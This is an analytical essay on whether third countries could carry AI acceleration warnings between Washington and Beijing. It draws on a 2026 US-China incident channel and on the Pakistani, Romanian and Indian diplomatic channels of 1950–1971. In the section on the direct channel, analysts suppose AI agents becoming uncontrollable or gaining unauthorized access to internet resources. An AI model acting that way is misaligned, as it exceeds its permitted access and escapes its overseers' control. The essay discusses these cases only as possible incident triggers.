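# Third-party intermediaries for AI acceleration warnings between rival powers

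## What an intermediary does, and why an AI warning might need one

In diplomacy, an intermediary is a state, person or body that carries messages between two governments that cannot or will not speak directly. Governments have long used intermediaries to arrange ceasefires, exchange prisoners and float offers they did not want to make in public. They could also use one to tell a rival that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are taking over AI research, and that progress may speed up sharply as each generation of systems helps to build the next one faster. Such a message is called an AI acceleration warning. A government that learns this is happening has to decide whether its main rival should hear of it, and from whom. The question matters most for the United States and China, the two leading rivals in the field. There is no public record of any government sending such a warning through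 a third party.

Such a warning would rest on a measurement and a forecast drawn from it. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published one such measurement in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, reporting that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic reported the figure about itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The forecast would be harder to defend, because the share cannot keep multiplying at that rate for long and there is no agreed formula for turning the share of research that AI leads into a rate of progress.

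The figure is also public, so any official in Beijing can read it. A warning from Washington would have to add something, most plausibly that the US government itself believes the trend is real, perhaps based on unpublished evidence from several companies.

If one power keeps quiet about an acceleration, a rival that finds out unaided may conclude that the other side was hiding a bid for lasting advantage. But a warning is also risky, because the rival would learn that it may soon fall further behind, which gives it a reason to steal, sabotage or skimp on safety testing to keep up. The receiver also has reason to doubt the warning, since the sender might exaggerate the speed-up to frighten the receiver into concessions, or play it down to keep the receiver calm. An acceleration warning with no evidence behind it is close to a pure case of what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that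 the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check.

### Relay, good offices and mediation

Intermediaries differ in how much they do with a message. The simplest role is relay, which means passing a message on unchanged, without adding information or judgment. The Swiss legation in Washington did this with Japan's offer to surrender in August 1945. A third party provides good offices when it helps bring two sides into contact, such as by carrying messages or hosting talks, as Norway did for the secret meetings between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993. In mediation, the intermediary goes beyond relay and selects, interprets, advises or proposes. At Camp David in 1978, President Carter and his staff wrote draft after draft of the agreement between Egypt and Israel.

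An intermediary's roles overlap in practice. An envoy who chooses when to deliver a message, or who casually remarks that the sender seemed to mean it, is doing more than relaying the message.

A protecting power is a state with a formal mandate to represent one country's interests in another where it has no embassy, as Switzerland has done for the United States in Iran since 1980. The United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, so they do not need one. A back channel is a secret line between leaders that bypasses their ordinary diplomatic services. It may involve no third party. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ran one with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, largely without the State Department's knowledge. Sometimes an intermediary carries the messages, as Pakistan did before the American opening to China in 1971. A direct channel,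 such as a hotline, connects the two rivals without an intermediary. The most likely carriers of an AI warning are middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic or technical weight that are not among the leading AI rivals.

### The direct channel agreed in September 2026

Anyone arguing for an intermediary has to account for the direct channel for AI that the United States and China have agreed to build. Their earlier talks on AI went poorly. The two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, and delegations met in Switzerland the following year. Four people who attended the Swiss talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, told the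 paper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries did agree in Peru, in November 2024, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but Sullivan said the incoming Trump administration then showed little interest in continuing the talks. The administration's view changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is notably good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments.

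On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal excluded chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement within the week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin from China's state news agency, listed a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two items, but called the first the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use that term for AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it respected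 the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

The two sides also differ on when their AI dialogue began. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that a first dialogue on AI had already taken place during the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, citing the US administration, described the November talks as the first.

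Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he gave no start date and did not explain how either side would handle an alert. A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the line or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in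 November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The definition of an incident is also unsettled. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, as possible topics for the dialogue. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA, the broadcaster funded by the US government, that a likely trigger for the channel would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the two sides to concentrate on accidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system unintentionally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Triolo added that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would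 then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Neither government has said whether an acceleration in research, without an accident, would count as an incident.

President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

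A single press report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the 27th as the date of the promised November round of the dialogue. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on the 24th, said only that the round was due that month. It is unclear whether it took place, since neither government appears to have released an account of it by early December. The channel is an agreement in principle with no known operating rules, and there is no public sign that anyone has used it.

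### Where direct lines have failed

Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the think tank IAPS, describes how older lines between Washington and Beijing have failed in crises. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again in 2001 after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Defense Telephone Link, a separate military line, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. China left it unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023 during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States. Beijing did not formally suspend the link either time, but after the Pelosi visit it cancelled several related military dialogues, which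 Karson and Koh judge made the link unusable in practice.

These episodes make only a limited case for an intermediary. The hotline equipment worked, but Beijing chose not to answer, and a government that refuses a rival's call can also refuse a neutral envoy. The two governments also kept talking through other channels. In 2001, the American ambassador in Beijing negotiated the release of the surveillance plane's crew over eleven days. A 48-hour delay would be a serious problem if an AI system were attacking power grids in several countries, but it matters much less for a trend that unfolds over months, like the one in Anthropic's figures between February and August.

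More worryingly, the governments have placed the new dialogue within their trade talks. Karson and Koh had suggested the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry as possible hosts, with support from technical agencies. The September session instead took place within the economic and trade consultations, under Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, and 聯合新聞網 reported that preparations for the next round were going through the same consultations. This gives the dialogue senior patrons, but also ties it to talks that either side may break off over tariffs, minerals or chips. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. In November the United States introduced new controls on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and on 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman denounced a "technological iron curtain", as Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing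 a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reported. The two governments could easily stop using an AI channel with no operating history during a dispute of this sort, even though the dispute would be about AI.

Some evidence suggests that an intermediary is unnecessary, because the United States and China had unusually frequent direct contact in late 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and then in Shenzhen, and a fourth meeting was due at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. The September agreement also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers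 from both sides held safety talks in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. Karson and Koh criticize existing lines but still want the AI incident channel to be strictly bilateral at the start, because they argue that fewer parties are easier to coordinate and have fewer competing agendas. The same reasoning counts against an intermediary, which is another party that could delay, leak or slant a message.

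### Access, deniability and credibility

An intermediary could add access, deniability or credibility, and it may supply one of these without the others.

Access means reaching someone who can act on the message when the two sides are not communicating through their usual channels. Washington and Beijing need little help with this while their presidents are meeting every couple of months. They would need it if relations broke down, but by then it would be hard to recruit an intermediary that neither side had dealt with before.

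An intermediary lets either government disown the exchange. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president with that view would have to explain himself at home if he formally told Beijing that American laboratories were close to automating their own research. A formal Chinese reply might look like acceptance of the American premise. Through a third country, each government could hear the other out without admitting anything. But a message that its sender can disown commits the sender to very little, and the receiver knows this.

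The Swiss talks of 2024 show why a warning might need a more credible messenger. The American delegation had face-to-face access and time to explain, but its warnings about runaway AI failed to persuade the Chinese officials, who evidently weighed the speaker's motive along with the argument. Beijing might take the same evidence more seriously from an intermediary it did not suspect of wanting to hold China back, particularly if that intermediary had experts who could examine the evidence themselves. To make the claims more believable, the intermediary state has to vouch for them rather than just pass on a sealed letter, and to vouch for them honestly it has to know whether they are true.

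The evidence covers these three contributions unevenly. Declassified files and reporting on live channels are most informative about access and deniability, because they document who could reach whom and who wanted to stay out of sight. They seldom show whether a leader believed a message because of who delivered it. The notification systems of international bodies show how governments arrange access in advance, usually with no deniability. Formal models and laboratory experiments address belief directly, but the models use abstract players and the experiments use volunteers with little at stake. Crisis statistics record how confrontations ended, but not whether the intermediary provided access, deniability or credibility.

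## The declassified record of Pakistan's channel between Washington and Beijing, 1969–1971

From August 1969 to July 1971, Yahya Khan, the general who ruled Pakistan, carried messages between President Nixon and Zhou Enlai, the premier of China. The United States and China then had no diplomatic relations. The exchange led to Henry Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing in July 1971 and to Nixon's visit the following February. Historians can follow it closely from the American side because Kissinger's office kept the messages together with the related cables and notes. Much of that material is now open, including a folder of 4 June 1971 that the CIA released as *Recent Messages Between US and PRC* (1971). *Who Invited Whom?* (Rodman, 1971), written by a Kissinger aide three months after Kissinger's trip, gives a dated chronology of the contacts.

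Washington and Beijing could already talk directly through occasional meetings between their diplomats in Warsaw. On 20 February 1970, the Chinese chargé d'affaires told the American ambassador there that Beijing would receive a special envoy of the president, so the central offer of the later exchange was first made through a direct channel. The Warsaw talks then lapsed. *Getting to Beijing* (Dube, 2011) attributes this to scheduling problems, the Vietnam War and the opening of other channels. More people also knew about the talks than Nixon wanted. Chiang Kai-shek, the president of Taiwan, wrote to him in March 1970 to object to the American approach at Warsaw. A few weeks earlier, Kissinger had told Beijing through Yahya that too many people saw formal diplomatic messages, and had offered a line to the White House that nobody outside it would know about. Nixon valued the Pakistani channel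 at least as much for its secrecy as for access to Beijing, and he mainly wanted to keep it secret from his own government.

The arrangement began with a misunderstanding. In August 1969, Nixon told Yahya that he wanted better relations with China. He had in mind something closer to relaying that message, but the Pakistanis thought he was asking them to use their influence in Beijing to promote an accommodation. An American diplomat in Pakistan learned of this and reported it. Kissinger wrote on the resulting memo that he wanted no discussion outside the White House. He then had Harold Saunders, a member of his staff, explain to Agha Hilaly, Pakistan's ambassador in Washington, that Yahya need only mention the American position in a low-key way at some natural moment.

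### The messages, October 1970 to July 1971

Nixon received Yahya in Washington on 25 October 1970, shortly before Yahya's planned visit to Beijing, and asked him to tell the Chinese that the United States would send a high-level personal representative to Beijing, or another convenient capital, to open direct secret communications. Yahya was in Beijing from 11 to 15 November, and Hilaly brought Zhou's reply to the White House on 9 December. Zhou said that he also spoke for Mao Zedong and Mao's deputy, Lin Biao, and that an envoy would be welcome in Beijing to discuss the American withdrawal from Taiwan. He added that Washington had sent messages through various sources before, but that this was the first to come "from a Head, through a Head, to a Head".

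On 16 December Kissinger called Hilaly to the White House and gave him an unsigned note in an envelope. Washington proposed in the note an early meeting to prepare for higher-level talks in Beijing, which would cover more than Taiwan. Kissinger made the more sensitive points aloud, telling Hilaly that the preparatory meeting could take place in Rawalpindi if it would not embarrass Yahya, and that it would not be difficult to withdraw American forces from Taiwan, apart from advisory and training missions. Hilaly included these remarks in his own record of the conversation.

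The note reached Beijing on 5 January 1971, according to Burr (2002), who edited a collection of these documents for the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. Zhou's reply, *Message from Premier Chou En Lai* (Chou, 1971), which uses the older spelling of his name, is dated 21 April, more than three months later. He wrote that "the situation of the time" had prevented an earlier reply, but did not explain further. He may have meant the fighting in Laos, which South Vietnamese troops had invaded in February with American air support. Zhou said that only direct discussions between senior people could restore relations, and that Beijing would publicly receive Nixon, Kissinger or the secretary of state. He added that the arrangements could be made through Yahya.

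Hilaly delivered this message on 27 April, and Kissinger gave him an oral message of thanks the next day. On 10 May, in *Message from President Nixon to Zhou Enlai*, Nixon (1971) accepted the invitation, proposed that Kissinger come first in strict secrecy, and asked that the two sides use no other channel. A separate note about arms talks with the Soviet Union followed on 20 May. Zhou replied on 29 May that Mao welcomed Nixon's visit, that the withdrawal of American forces from the Taiwan area was the first question to settle, and that Kissinger might come between 15 and 20 June. He doubted that the trip could stay secret and suggested that Kissinger consider coming openly. Kissinger needed time to invent a pretext, so he proposed 9 to 11 July instead.

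Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing. According to the Office of the Historian's *South Asia Crisis, 1971*, part of the State Department's documentary history, he reached Rawalpindi on 8 July, and his cover story was that he had a stomach illness and was resting at a hill resort. In *My Talks with Chou En-lai*, Kissinger (1971) told Nixon he had spent seventeen hours with Zhou in two days. On 15 July, Nixon announced on television that he would visit China.

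The dates roughly separate the time Pakistan took to carry each message from the time the recipient took to answer it. For messages to China, the carrying time ends when Yahya or his government handed them over, so the answering time includes any delay between the Chinese embassy in Pakistan and Zhou's office.

| Message | Sent | Delivered | Carrying time | Recipient's thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
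| Nixon's offer of an envoy | 25 October 1970 | 11–15 November | 17–21 days | Under 5 days; Zhou apparently answered during Yahya's visit |
| Zhou's reply | By 15 November | 9 December | At least 24 days | 7 days |
| American note | 16 December | 5 January 1971 | 20 days | 106 days |
| Zhou's answer | 21 April | 27 April | 6 days | 1 day for oral thanks, 13 for a full reply |
| Nixon's acceptance | 10 May | 19 May | 9 days | 10 days |
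| Note on arms talks | 20 May | About 22 May | About 2 days | No separate reply |
| Zhou's letter | 29 May | 2 June | 4 days | 2 days |

Zhou's letter arrived 220 days after Nixon's request. Excluding the note on arms talks, Pakistan took about 80 of those days to carry messages, and the two governments took about 140 to decide how to answer them. A single Chinese pause accounts for 106 of the 140 days. Apart from that pause, the governments took only about 34 days to decide, less than half the time Pakistan took to carry the messages. Weeks of delay in delivery would be hard to accept for news about AI.

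Much of the early delay came from Yahya's decision to deliver the first message in person. It is less clear why Zhou's reply then took over three weeks to reach Washington, though a cyclone devastated East Pakistan that November and the country voted in December. Later delivery times seem to depend on the length of the message. Hilaly passed on the oral thanks of 28 April the same evening, and Yahya gave them to the Chinese ambassador on 1 May. The longer message of 10 May took a week just to reach Yahya in Lahore. At the end of May the Pakistanis sent Kissinger a four-line summary of Zhou's letter and told him the full text would follow "by safe means".

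### Who knew, and what Yahya added

Messages from Washington normally went from Kissinger to Hilaly, then to Yahya, then to the Chinese ambassador in Pakistan, and replies came back the same way. According to The News' *The general who opened China* (2026), only three Pakistanis knew the whole secret: Yahya, Hilaly and the foreign secretary, Sultan Khan. The article is a newspaper comment written to draw a flattering parallel with Pakistan's role between Washington and Tehran in 2026, so its details need some caution. The American papers do support its picture of Hilaly working alone. Joseph Farland, the American ambassador in Pakistan, thought Hilaly trusted neither his own staff nor his foreign ministry.

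Farland was left out until May 1971. Kissinger then cabled him through the CIA, asking him to find a personal excuse to fly to the United States. Farland told the State Department that he had an offer of more than two million dollars for his family's coal holdings, and on 7 May he met Kissinger at a private house in Palm Springs. Kissinger also had the Navy set up a special line to Karachi. For this, a civilian employee travelled there as a tourist to teach the naval attaché a new cipher system. From then on, Farland arranged the practical details of the trip with Yahya and gave Kissinger a second way to reach him.

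Yahya had already let the secret slip once, in December 1970, when he told Farland that he had raised Nixon's concerns with Zhou. Farland (1970), in *Telegram From the Embassy in Pakistan to the Department of State*, reported this to Secretary of State William Rogers as well as to Kissinger. A White House aide warned Kissinger that "this cat is out of the bag" and told the State Department that Nixon had only expressed interest in better relations.

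The same telegram shows that Yahya did more than relay messages. He gave Farland his own impression that Chinese officials were much more relaxed about the United States than before. In May he told Farland that he had recommended that Zhou meet Kissinger personally. Hilaly also offered his own views. In late April 1971, Rogers and his department's spokesman, neither of whom knew about the channel, annoyed Beijing with public remarks about China. Hilaly advised Yahya to tell the Chinese ambassador that Nixon's press conference of 29 April looked like an attempt to repair the damage. Nixon's secrecy about the channel had helped to cause the trouble, since officials who were unaware of it could hardly avoid contradicting it.

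On 28 April Kissinger also asked Hilaly to have Yahya tell Zhou, as Yahya's own opinion, that Nixon was anxious to handle the negotiations himself and that Beijing should not discuss them with other American politicians. Yahya did so. Coming from him, the request could pass as a friend's advice. Nixon could hardly have made it in his own name without showing how much he feared that a rival politician, probably a Democrat, would get to Beijing first. But if Zhou had noticed the practice, it would have weakened the channel, because he could no longer have known which of Yahya's opinions were really Yahya's.

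The messages had no signatures or codes to prove who had written them. When Kissinger described Zhou's April answer to Farland, he called it a message "probably written by the Chinese", which suggests he was not quite certain even then. Both sides relied mainly on Yahya's standing and his personal dealings with each of them. They also cited earlier messages by date to show that they had received them, and Zhou's letter of 29 May listed three. Actions helped as well. In October 1969 Kissinger told Hilaly that Yahya might let the Chinese know that two American destroyers were leaving the Taiwan Strait, and Beijing later released two Americans. Washington had already decided to withdraw the destroyers to save money, so the signal required little sacrifice, but it showed that whoever was speaking through Pakistan knew what the US Navy was about to do.

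American trust in Pakistan had limits. At Palm Springs, Kissinger asked whether it would be better to meet in Pakistan, where the Pakistanis would record the conversation, or in China, where the Chinese would. Farland preferred China, and Kissinger agreed.

### The note on arms talks

The note of 20 May 1971 comes closest in this exchange to telling a rival about a strategic development. That day Nixon announced progress in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments had agreed to concentrate that year on limiting anti-ballistic missiles, which are designed to shoot down incoming warheads, and to agree at the same time on some limits on offensive weapons. Kissinger handed Hilaly the note for the Chinese government at ten past twelve, and also cabled it to Farland to give to Yahya in person. According to Rodman, the Chinese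 received it on 22 May.

In his note, Nixon first informed Beijing of the announcement, in case it had not heard, and quoted the public statement. He added that his policy was to conclude no agreement directed against China, and that Kissinger was ready to discuss the subject when he met the Chinese.

The assurance addressed a real fear. Dube recounts that in August 1969 a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviets destroyed China's nuclear installations. The following spring, staff at the Chinese embassy in Paris told a professor working with UNESCO that Washington was colluding with Moscow in a pincer movement against China, and the professor reported this to Kissinger. Beijing might well have read a Soviet-American agreement on missiles as part of the same scheme.

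Apart from a promise, though, the note contained nothing Beijing could not have read in a newspaper. Beijing had little reason to believe the promise and could not check it until the agreement appeared a year later. Nixon did take a small risk by making it, which counted in its favour, since Moscow would have disliked learning that he was privately reassuring China about the US-Soviet negotiations. An AI acceleration warning based on published figures would have much the same weakness, because the government would be adding only its word to news that was already public.

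Little in the record shows how Zhou interpreted the note. His letter of 29 May thanked Yahya for three messages, including one of 22 May, but then discussed the visit and Taiwan without mentioning arms talks. Arms talks did come up when Kissinger returned to Beijing that October, according to the document list in *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement* (Burr, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2002). Pakistan's role was to deliver the note quickly and privately. Nothing in the American papers suggests that Yahya vouched for the promise, and he had no way of knowing whether Nixon would keep it.

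### Romania and Paris

Nixon also approached Beijing through Romania. On 26 October 1970, the day after he saw Yahya, he told President Nicolae Ceaușescu that he was ready to exchange high-level representatives with Beijing. Ceaușescu sent his vice-premier to China, and on 11 January 1971 the Romanian ambassador in Washington, Corneliu Bogdan, delivered Zhou's answer. Zhou said, much as he had through Pakistan, that Beijing would receive an envoy if Washington had a proposal for settling the Taiwan question. He added that since Nixon had visited Bucharest and Belgrade, he would be welcome in Beijing too. Rodman called this the first mention of a presidential visit by either side, apart from a casual comment Nixon had made to *Time* magazine.

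A round trip through the Romanian channel took 77 days, compared with 45 through Pakistan's, but the Romanian channel worked and carried the bigger news. In a note on Kissinger's report, Nixon worried that the United States appeared "too eager".

Attempts to reach Beijing through Paris produced much less. In the spring of 1970 the UNESCO professor told Kissinger that low-ranking staff inspired by the Cultural Revolution, among them a chauffeur and a switchboard operator, in a sense ran the Chinese embassy there. In June the White House prepared an offer of secret talks for General Vernon Walters, an American officer in Paris, to deliver. Rodman's chronology lists this as an approach to the Chinese, but in a September memo summarized by Dube, Kissinger told Nixon that Walters had still not managed to convey the offer. Kissinger also tried Jean Sainteny, a former French official and old friend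 who had helped arrange his secret talks with the North Vietnamese and knew people at the Chinese embassy. He wanted Sainteny's reports at once and wrote on one memo that the matter was "as important as anything we might do".

The accounts differ on what happened to the last Paris message. Burr writes that on 27 April 1971 Kissinger was about to contact Sainteny again when Hilaly arrived with Zhou's answer. Rodman wrote that the message left before Hilaly arrived and that it reached the Chinese on 29 April. Burr's version looks more likely, because the dates Rodman gave for the Chinese receiving American messages that spring (29 April, 17 May and 22 May) are exactly those in Zhou's letter of thanks to Yahya. They also fit the dates when the Pakistani messages reached Yahya. Farland reported, for instance, that Yahya received Nixon's acceptance on 17 May and gave it to the Chinese ambassador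 on the 19th. Rodman may have taken his dates from Zhou's letter and attached the first one to the wrong message.

Pakistan's line became the main one, and Zhou gave two reasons in December 1970: the message had passed between heads of government, and Pakistan was a great friend of China. Rank alone cannot explain it, since Romania's Ceaușescu was also a head of state, although he sent a deputy to Beijing while Yahya went himself. Romania also belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, so a leak to Moscow was an obvious danger even though Ceaușescu was often at odds with the Soviets. Pakistan bordered China, and Yahya could hide an American visitor and lend him an airliner. These advantages mattered a great deal by May 1971, but less in the previous autumn, when nobody had agreed to a visit.

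The choice of carrier may also have made little difference. Burr, citing the historian Chen Jian, writes that Mao asked four Chinese marshals in 1969 to report on world politics, and that two of them proposed playing "the card of the United States" against Moscow. If both governments wanted contact this much, any discreet messenger might have done, and the similar replies that Zhou sent through Pakistan and Romania support this. Pakistan was also no longer necessary after Kissinger's trip, because American and Chinese officials set up their own secret line in Paris, which largely replaced Yahya's, according to Burr and colleagues. The shared interest probably explains why the two sides made contact, and Pakistan's secrecy and geography explain why Kissinger set out from Rawalpindi.

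### The price of depending on Yahya

While Yahya was carrying these messages, his army was killing large numbers of his citizens. In December 1970 the Awami League, a party based in East Pakistan, won a majority in the national assembly. Yahya postponed the assembly, and on 25 March 1971 his troops began a violent crackdown in the east. An estimated ten million people fled to India. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the league's leader, later put the dead at about three million, a figure that remains disputed. On 6 April Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, sent a message dissenting from his government's silence. He wrote that the term genocide applied.

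Zhou's invitation reached the White House on 27 April. Nixon wrote, "To all hands. Don't squeeze Yahya at this time," on Kissinger's paper on policy options for Pakistan, dated 28 April. *The Tilt* (Gandhi, 2002) reproduces the note with other records of American policy in the crisis.

Kissinger's talk with Farland at Palm Springs on 7 May ties that policy to the channel more plainly. Pakistan was running out of money, and Kissinger said he would tell Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, that Yahya had to be kept afloat for six more months because "this is the only channel we have". Farland did not think West Pakistan could hold the east in the long run, but Kissinger replied that they needed only six months. Farland then suggested using the delivery of Nixon's message as leverage to get some things done in East Pakistan. Kissinger refused, saying the two matters had to stay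 separate. At noon three days later, he handed Hilaly Nixon's acceptance. That afternoon Nixon told Hilaly and another Pakistani official that the United States would do nothing to complicate Yahya's situation or embarrass him.

Kissinger was wrong that there was no other channel, since Romania had delivered a message from Zhou in January. He may have meant that Pakistan was the only channel he trusted, or he may have wanted an argument that would persuade McNamara.

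Historians treat the channel as one of several reasons for the policy. Gandhi lists Pakistan's role in the China initiative alongside Nixon's attachment to Yahya, his dislike of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, and Kissinger's taste for power politics. *Superpower Relations, Backchannels, and the Subcontinent* (Nichter and Moss, 2010) surveys the literature and finds that most writers have condemned the policy. Nichter and Moss accept that Nixon and Kissinger distorted a regional conflict by viewing it in Cold War terms, but argue that the response was logical given what the two men believed. They also cite Kissinger's statement that, before July 1971, he wanted above all to preserve the special channel to China.

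The timing suggests a limit to the channel's influence. The channel can help explain the American silence between April and July, when Nixon needed Yahya to deliver messages and hide Kissinger's trip. It cannot by itself explain why Nixon sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal in December, during the war between India and Pakistan, because by then he could reach Beijing through Paris. Burr and colleagues connect that period to China in a different way, writing that Kissinger believed siding with Pakistan would impress Beijing by showing that the United States was willing to contain Soviet influence. Nixon's protection of Yahya had also become personal. In August he wrote to Yahya by hand that people who wanted a more peaceful world would "forever be in your debt".

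The secrecy also hurt relations with Japan. Washington and Tokyo had an understanding that they would coordinate any change in policy towards China, but Nixon gave Japan no advance notice of Kissinger's trip. The Japanese called this one of the Nixon shocks, together with the devaluation of the dollar and the import surcharge that followed in August, and Burr and colleagues judge that these shocks soured relations for years. A secret direct line would have done the same damage, because it came from hiding the opening to China rather than from using Pakistan. The harm in East Pakistan did come from using Pakistan, because Nixon was protecting his intermediary.

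### The missing Chinese record

Almost everything known about the exchange comes from American files. China's archives from the period are largely closed to everyone except Communist Party insiders. Burr and colleagues published translated extracts from an official Chinese history, but these cover later visits and seem to draw partly on Kissinger's memoirs, which are also unreliable. Kissinger wrote that Taiwan came up only briefly in his first session with Zhou, but it takes up nearly a fifth of the American record of that meeting. Without Chinese documents, historians cannot say why Beijing paused for 106 days, how Yahya presented the messages to the Chinese ambassador, or whether Zhou believed Nixon more readily because Pakistan was involved.

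This case is also hard to apply to warnings because Nixon was using the channel to send and receive an invitation. Both governments wanted the meeting, and each could easily test the other by proposing a date and seeing whether the other side came. A warning about a rival's growing strength is unwelcome, and the government that receives it may have to decide how to respond long before it can find out whether the warning was true.

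## Warnings passed through third countries, and whether they were believed

Zhou Enlai used India to send Washington a threat two decades before he invited Nixon to Beijing through Pakistan. North Korea had invaded the South in June 1950. By late September, American-led United Nations forces were winning, and President Truman had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas, or cross it and unify the country. China borders North Korea, and in early September the CIA estimated that 210,000 Chinese troops were in Manchuria, near the frontier. The United States had no diplomats in Beijing, but India had an ambassador there, K. M. Panikkar.

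On the night of 2 October, Zhou told Panikkar that American troops were trying to cross the parallel and widen the war. If they did, he said, China could not sit by and do nothing. He asked Panikkar to report this to Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister. The Chinese record of the meeting, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), contains no explicit promise to send troops. Zhou said *women yao guan*, which can mean anything from "we will concern ourselves with it" to "we will deal with it". In the archive's English summary, China would "take charge of the issue".

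Washington received a much blunter version. Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American diplomats on 5 October that China would send troops across the frontier to help defend North Korea if US forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Zhou does not make that exception in the Chinese record, although he did say that one report of a crossing left it unclear whether the soldiers were South Korean or American. Panikkar may have spelled out what he took Zhou to mean, or the editors who published the Chinese text in 1990 may have left something out. If Panikkar added the exception, he made the warning clearer instead of only relaying it.

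The warning travelled quickly compared with messages sent through the Pakistani channel. One copy went through London, where the American embassy cabled it to Washington on 3 October, according to a footnote to Penfield (1951), a later telegram from the same embassy. The State Department received it that morning, about a day after the meeting, and sent it on to General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces. Panikkar had feared that even this would be too slow, and told Zhou that the Americans might cross the parallel within twelve hours, while Delhi would need eighteen to do anything useful. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' business. But American troops waited south of the parallel for several more days while Washington sought approval from the UN General Assembly, so Truman had time to change his mind.

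### Why Washington discounted the warning

Officials disagreed about the warning from the start. Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, traced their reactions through American files from September and October 1950. Alan Kirk, the ambassador in Moscow, called Zhou's message a "ploy". Dean Rusk, who oversaw East Asia at the State Department, saw it as little more than blackmail, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson leaned toward the same view. U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on Northeast Asia, thought it was probably a bluff but advised sending only South Korean troops north in case it was not. The department's China office, under O. Edmund Clubb, wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff".

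The warnings were doubted partly because many State Department officials distrusted Panikkar. In a memo on 2 October, the CIA also told Truman that India was biased against American actions in Korea and that its warnings should not be trusted. Ovodenko presents this memo as a response to Zhou's midnight message, but the State Department learned of that message only on the 3rd, so the CIA must have been dismissing India's earlier warnings. The complaint about bias had some basis, because India wanted the Americans to stop at the parallel and so had reason to pass on a Chinese threat whether or not it believed the threat. Game theorists have since studied how a messenger's bias affects what a receiver should believe.

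But Washington also discounted similar warnings that had not come from India. In late September the Dutch chargé in Beijing reported that Chinese leaders were thinking of armed intervention if US forces crossed the 38th parallel. Kirk (1950), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, sent on 29 September, rejected both this report and Panikkar's for a reason unrelated to either messenger. He argued that the logical time for China to intervene had been the summer, when UN forces were defending a small corner of the peninsula. He suspected that Beijing was using its press and its contacts with foreign diplomats to bluff the UN, in which case hearing the same warning from more diplomats would not make it more credible.

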